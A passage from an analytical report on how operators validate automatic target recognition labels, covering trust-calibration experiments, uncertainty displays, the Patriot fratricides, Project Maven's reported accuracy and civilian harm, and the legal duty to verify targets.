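The best evidence for a practical benefit comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

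An ATR operator has less opportunity to do this. A pilot who treats the wrong part of the aircraft for ice can feel that the problem persists and try something else, but an analyst who confirms a false label usually gets no sign of the error. The pilots may have benefited from having both a changing score and an aircraft that responded to their actions. The closest equivalent in ATR is when the system observes a vehicle several times and its score rises or falls before the operator has to decide.

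Aids also differ in whether they describe a situation or recommend an action. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared the two in the same kind of icing task, with 27 pilots in three groups of nine. Accurate information helped in either form. Inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than those with no aid, particularly when it came as a command. By analogy, an ATR display that shows "launcher, 0.80" should do less harm when it is wrong than one that shows "engage", because the operator still has to decide what to do. However, the experiment did not involve identifying vehicles, and its groups were small.

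### A bar and ten dots in virtual reality

US Army researchers studied a task closer to a battlefield decision. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), 36 soldiers used camouflage to identify a figure walking toward them as friend or enemy. The figure started 50 or 75 meters away, and its camouflage was purely friendly, purely enemy, or a mixture of the two as close as 51 to 49. A box surrounded the figure in every trial. In two of the three blocks, a threat estimate also appeared above the box, either as a bar that filled up as the estimate rose or as a row of ten dots, with eight filled for an estimate of 75%.

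The estimate changed ten times a second, an idea taken from hypothetical outcome plots, which show uncertainty as a series of possible values. Large jumps in the estimate meant that it was uncertain. As the figure approached, the simulated system became more accurate and its estimate steadier. The researchers expected the displays to improve accuracy, and they expected the dots to work best because people often understand counts better than percentages.

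Neither prediction held. Among the 29 soldiers with usable data, there was little evidence that the display affected the overall error rate, which depended mainly on distance and how mixed the camouflage was. But the displays may have changed one kind of mistake. The table shows the estimated share of wrong answers when the camouflage was purely friendly or purely enemy.

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
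|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m | Bar | 10% | 27% |
| 50 m | Dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m | Bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m | Dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were careful about calling anyone an enemy, so those answers were more often right. At the longer distance, they lost this caution with both the bar and the dots. Their "enemy" answers became worse, and their "friendly" answers did not improve. In combat, a wrong "enemy" answer can mean firing on one's own side. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the figure was hard to see. If so, they relied on it when it was least accurate, because the simulated system improved only as the figure approached.

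The finding needs confirmation. The published rate of "enemy" answers with the bar, 39%, lies far outside its published range of 1% to 22%, so at least one of those figures is a misprint. The ranges for the box alone (6% to 34%) and for the dots (20% to 47%) overlap considerably. The researchers detected caution with the box and not with the other displays, which is weaker than showing that the displays differed. They also inferred trust from the soldiers' answers. A programming error delayed the distant figures by about a second, so the experiment can't show whether the displays saved time.

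### Four words instead of two

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared two sets of alarm words in a simulated subway baggage check. A simple alarm reported "Danger" or "Safe". A likelihood alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images the system was less sure about. A third version hid the images that the system judged safe. The study used 18 graduate students, six at each of three reliability levels (70%, 80% and 90%), and told them how reliable the system was. Participants had nine seconds for each image, and 30% of the images contained a weapon or other forbidden item.

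At 70% and 80% reliability, sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two alarms. At 90%, the students did worse with the likelihood alarm. Their d′ with it was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the system alone, whereas with the simple alarm they did about 11% better than the system. Response times did not differ significantly. Students at the lowest reliability level tended to rate the likelihood alarm best, and those at the highest level preferred the version that hid safe images, but nearly all the differences in trust could have been due to chance.

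The likelihood alarm contains all the information in the simple one. A student who treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" would have had exactly the simple alarm, so the extra words could hurt only if students used them badly. The design gave them some reason to. These are the expected results for 100 images at 90% reliability:

| Alarm | Message | Images | With a forbidden item | Share |
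|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Danger | 34 | 27 | 79% |
| Simple | Safe | 66 | 3 | 5% |
| Likelihood | Danger | 27 | 24 | 89% |
| Likelihood | Warning | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Likelihood | Possible safe | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Likelihood | Safe | 57 | 1 | 2% |

More than half of the bags labelled "Warning" were harmless, although the label counted as advice that an item was present. "Danger" meant something different in the two alarms, even though the instructions defined it the same way. An ATR display that uses word labels should therefore show how often each one is correct.

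Even so, the new words can hardly explain the whole drop, because they appeared on only 16 images in 100. If a student had misjudged all 16 and got the other 84 right, d′ would have been about 1.9 to 2.0, still slightly above the observed average. The students must also have made many mistakes on images marked "Danger" or "Safe". Perhaps the longer list of messages distracted them, or a few of the six had a bad session. Zhou recruited 21 students but explains the exclusion of only one. This is another reason to wait for a larger study before concluding that graded alarms do harm.

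Other research suggests that people make poor use of the extra information. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty in every trial. The aid had a high d′ of 3, but people working with it performed almost as badly as the least efficient models of how two sources might be combined. If a person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 made independent errors, combining their evidence perfectly would give a d′ of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6.

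Visual displays of uncertainty have not closed this gap. *Visualization of Uncertainty Aids Spatial Judgments but Fails to Improve Metacognitive Efficiency* (2017) found that showing uncertainty only slightly improved both people's spatial judgments and their ability to judge their own accuracy. In a sonar experiment the same year, Fletcher and colleagues found that rings showing likelihood did not help.

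### Displays that still need testing

One proposal is to use natural frequencies, which are counts that include the base rate. Instead of 0.90, a display might read, "Of 100 objects with this score in this area, about 16 were targets." Both parts of the proposal have some support. People often reason better with counts, and the students in the drone experiment relied more on the detector when it was silent if they had its predictive values. The Army's ten dots tested the proposal only partly, because eight full dots are a count but don't show how many similar figures had turned out to be enemies. Writing such a sentence also requires knowing the local base rate, and a count carried over from another area would be as misleading as an old score.

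A display could also show the sensor evidence separately from the prior. For the return on the civilian road, it might show that launchers make up 1% of traffic, that this return is 5.5 times as likely from a launcher as from other traffic, and that the resulting probability is 5%. An operator with fresh intelligence could change the first figure, and would be less likely to apply the base rate twice. The separation isn't perfect, because the second figure also depends on the mix of other traffic. Near the garrison, where that traffic includes more military trucks, it would be only 3.7 for the same return. None of the experiments described here tested this format.

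Showing several candidate labels has a longer history in the field. Richards and colleagues wanted analysts to see the confidence in competing hypotheses as well as in the declared target. The right decision can depend on what else the object might be. Prediction sets are one way to choose the candidates. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* reports that people classified ordinary images and text more accurately with prediction sets than with lists of a fixed length. Engineers have computed such sets for radar images, but they tested the software, not analysts using it. Long lists could also clutter a map. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a simulation for comparing two ways to show uncertain target identities, a written label and a dot that gives details when the user hovers over it.

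A display can also show an explicit "unknown". Engineers have tested how well software rejects unknown vehicles, but those tests don't show how operators read the word. The combat identification experiments come closest to showing this, and they suggest that people need to know what an "unknown" usually means. An ATR display should therefore use different words for the two cases that Leap separated: a label withheld until another look and a vehicle outside the library.

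The remaining proposal is to have operators record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Suppose an analyst with a d′ of 1.25 and no bias toward either answer judges an unmarked image, and the system then gives its label a calibrated score of 0.80. This analyst says "target" 2.8 times as often for targets as for non-targets. If the two judgments are independent, agreement raises the probability that the label is correct to 92%, and disagreement lowers it to 59%. These calculations are not valid if the analyst saw the score first, because it may have influenced the judgment. Engineers could also use these records to measure how accurate analysts are without the system, which they need to know to measure overtrust.

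Recording an answer does not make people stick to it. In the drone experiment where the robot gave random advice, participants always answered before hearing the advice, and they still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. They could not look at the image again, as analysts can, so the result may overstate the problem for analysts. The procedure would require keeping both the first and final answers on file, and it takes time. An analyst with two minutes per image could perhaps do it only for labels that might lead to an attack.

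## What is known about validation in military use?

Armed forces publish little about how their operators validate labels. A few official investigations document what went wrong in particular cases. Most other information comes from officials describing their own programs, or from journalists who often can't name their sources.

### The Patriot misidentifications of 2003

The best-investigated case involves the Patriot, an American air-defense system whose software classifies the aircraft and missiles its radar tracks. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire, checked for a friendly identification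 signal and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

The board found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The crew had also trained to recognize generic threats rather than to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Eleven days later, Patriot operators mistook an American F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and fired on it, killing the pilot.

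In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If the software had recognized all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile labels, nearly a third of all its missile labels. The real risk was greater, because several batteries could observe the same flight.

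The task force also found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust it. That approach suits a heavy missile attack but not a situation where many friendly aircraft are flying. The task force recommended more operator involvement, although the Tornado case shows that a human decision adds little if the person has only a minute to decide and almost no independent evidence.

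### What the Maven Smart System does

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone footage. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. The fullest unclassified description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The platform combines drone video, satellite images, radar (including SAR), signals intelligence and documents on one map. Maven's recognition software is separate and feeds its results into the platform.

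A possible target appears in a yellow box with a label. In the same program, the user can validate the label, compare nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. Analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, a step CSIS calls quick and straightforward. CSIS also concludes that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its article gives evidence for the gain in speed but no error rates to support the claim about quality.

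Official statements emphasize how few people the system needs. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's image-recognition models, said 20 people at Fort Bragg had matched or exceeded the performance of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study, describes the Army exercises behind this comparison. The comparison concerns how much work the 20 people could handle, not how many of their identifications were correct.

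### Accuracy and confidence figures

Several figures for Maven's accuracy are public, mostly through the journalist Katrina Manson, who covered the program for Bloomberg and wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the book, and *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) repeats other figures from it that The Intercept had cited. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, gives an earlier figure.

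| Period or conditions | Reported figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, Middle East, December 2017 | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings | Defense One, cited by Trajectory Magazine |
| First use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Manson's book, cited by Kraus |
| First models, on new terrain in uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Manson's book, relayed by Bot Mutiny |
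| Tanks, reported in February 2024 | About 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts; below 30% for Maven in snow | Manson for Bloomberg |

These figures probably don't all measure the same thing. "More than half of detections wrong" describes predictive value, while the Bloomberg figures seem to be hit rates. If so, they don't show that the analysts were better at telling tanks from other objects, because the false-alarm rates are missing. If the analysts also called 20% of other objects tanks and the software only 1%, the software would have the higher d′ (2.6 versus 1.8) despite its lower hit rate.

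The drop in performance in snow is easier to interpret, because such failures are to be expected when familiar vehicles look different to the sensor. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, adds that the software struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labeled images. In 2021–22, the program narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

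The 2024 figures describe software that engineers have since changed, so they don't measure Maven's current performance. No later recognition rate seems to be public. CSIS reports that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the 2023–24 exercises, but gives no number. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the 2026 war with Iran.

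Even less is public about confidence scores. CSIS describes Maven's boxes and labels but doesn't mention scores, so it is unclear whether users see a score for each detection, whether the score includes a prior, or whether anyone has checked its calibration where the military uses it.

The Pentagon may also lack some of the records it would need for such a check, since counting how often labels were right requires connecting each strike to the label that led to it. In 2024, a senior technology official at U.S. Central Command told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets for airstrikes in Iraq. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports that the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from those strikes. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), a commentary by a critic of autonomous weapons, reports that when asked about AI's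 role in the strikes, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

Manson's book contains the most detailed public account of someone validating Maven's output. An Army artillery targeter was skeptical of the system at first but came around to it. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) retells how he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little indication of why the machine had flagged them. Manson argues that the pace is eroding people's ability to check the results.

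This is one officer's recollection. He may have stopped looking properly, or he may have learned that most flags were right and that the images gave him little reason to overrule them. We can't tell which from his account, because it doesn't include how accurate the flags were, how well he would have done alone or how many he rejected. It does show that validation can become a series of quick confirmations, which matters to anyone relying on the phrase "a human approved it".

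The same book includes cases in which the software detected something people had missed. Kraus reports that during a raid in the program's early days, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case in which the benefit is disputed, from the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State's leader. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software apparently detected the vehicle correctly, but as in the Kabul strike, the detection did not establish who was inside.

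### How long can a validation take?

The time people spend on each Maven detection isn't public, but the reported volumes allow a rough estimate. According to Kraus, an American corps that used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine in 2022 shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. GZERO Media reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterward.

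The 5,000 figure appears to be a claim about capacity. Newsmax reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Citing CSIS, it says the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

Suppose a cell of 20 people works in two 12-hour shifts, so ten are on duty at any time and provide 240 working hours a day. In the most generous case, they spend all their time validating, and each target needs one check. In a less generous case, they spend a quarter of their time validating and review ten detections for every one that becomes a target. Both sets of assumptions are invented.

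| Targets per day | Time per validation, generous case | Time per validation, less generous case |
|---|---|---|
| 267 | 54 minutes | 81 seconds |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 4 seconds |

The result depends far more on the assumptions than on the reported volumes. The Haifa analysts spent about four seconds on each vehicle and confirmed about 40% of the marked non-targets. The designers of SAIP, the 1990s radar system, allowed an analyst two minutes for an urgent report. The military would need about 70 people validating around the clock to give two minutes to each of the 50,000 detections behind 5,000 targets.

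These are not estimates for the Iran war, because the number of people who reviewed those targets isn't public and planners had probably prepared many of the targets in advance. The Georgetown study of the Army exercises describes a more explicit goal, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The system and its users should eventually help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. However, not every tactical decision is a validation, and some may need several people.

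Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 raised the problem of speed and warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Central Command has said AI helps shorten some processes from hours or days to seconds.

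Faster targeting doesn't necessarily mean less checking. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. On those figures, software that gathered all the data instantly could cut an hour's work to 1.8 minutes, making it 33 times faster without reducing the time spent on analysis.

An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these gains would be fiftyfold and leave the same staff 1.2 minutes for the whole process, so analysis time would have to shrink by at least a third. Cukor's percentages and the official's multiples are both rough, so the calculation shows only that unchanged quality becomes harder to believe as the claimed speed increases, unless the military adds reviewers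 or the software takes over part of the analysis.

Discussions of validation time often cite a figure of 20 seconds from reporting on the Israeli system Lavender. In 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The Israeli military disputed this description. Lavender reportedly did not recognize vehicles in sensor images, so the figure is not evidence about how operators validate ATR labels.

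### Civilian harm in Somalia

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, which collects local reports of strikes and the people they kill, published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia. It compares the two years on either side of Maven's arrival there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
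|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 19 fewer than the minimum count. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 in 64 to over 30 in 153, but chance could easily produce a difference that size.

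The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted a requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. A retired general who had commanded special operations in Africa told The Intercept (2019) that the standard of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking commanders authorize strikes, according to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026). These changes could explain both the additional strikes and the harm. They preceded Maven by about nine months, so the "before" period already includes strikes under the looser rules.

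December 2017 is also a poor marker for the use of AI. Kraus reports that the special operators who first received the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, and that its detections began to help them only later. Some strikes in the "after" period therefore probably had no help from Maven. Shabibi (2026) acknowledges in *Maven's dawn* that the number of strikes Maven did help with is classified.

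The Intercept concludes that no evidence supports advocates' claims that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support that conclusion, but they don't show that AI increased harm either. Maven could have made strikes more frequent by finding more targets, made each strike safer by finding civilians whom people had missed, or done both. Separating these effects would require records for every proposed strike showing what the software detected, what the operator decided and who was later found to have been there.

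According to Bot Mutiny, the article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but did not address the counts. The military and Airwars have long disagreed about the number of deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived tally of the campaign since 2007, puts civilian deaths at 91 to 167, while American forces had confirmed five. An accuracy rate for the strikes would differ greatly depending on the count used.

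### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. Reports of the death toll range from about 120 children to nearly 200 children and teachers. Weapons analysts identified the missile from its fragments. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and its known findings come from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Other outlets have repeated their account.

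By that account, the land had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. Satellite images had shown changes for years, including separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

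Before the Minab school strike, staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target preparation that had once taken hours. The military had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

The officials blamed excessive reliance on AI, among other causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added tools for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

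If the officials are right, the staff treated the absence of a warning as evidence that the target was valid. That inference is justified only if the system would usually have warned of a problem. The absence of a warning gives some reassurance if the system flags 90% of outdated records, but none if it doesn't check for them.

The known error is an old database entry, which both people and software carried forward. None of this shows that AI chose the school or that recognition software mislabeled it. A fresh recognition check might have caught the error if it had looked for signs of a school. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack, but his statement doesn't establish that anyone examined a recent image of the building.

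### What the rules require

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. In case of doubt, they must consider a person a civilian and presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is not being used for military action. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

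The treaty sets no threshold for how much doubt triggers these presumptions. When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule about persons applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. Britain also took "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is approaching can't do the same checks as a planner choosing a fixed building weeks ahead. An attacker has a weaker case that verification was infeasible if its own schedule caused the lack of time, as reportedly happened at Minab.

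The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. However, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions to verify targets. In earlier editions, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Since revising the manual in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Whether an ATR score indicates this depends on the local base rate as well as on the score.

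The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers the design and use of autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it also requires realistic testing and displays that trained operators can readily understand. It does not define "appropriate" in terms of a minimum time, a number of reviewers or an error rate.

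It is debatable how far the directive covers a platform like Maven, because Maven helps people choose targets but other equipment does the firing. CSET calls it a decision-support system, but Kraus reports that Gen. Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps that used it to help Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it was a weapons system. The duty to verify a target applies either way, because it falls on the people who plan and decide on the attack.

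The treaty, the manual and the directive set no numerical confidence level. A unit that lets its operators accept only labels scored above 0.90 has chosen that cutoff itself, and the right value depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as in the earlier threshold formula. A score above the cutoff doesn't settle the legal question, because an operator can be sure that an object is a truck and still doubt that it is a military objective.
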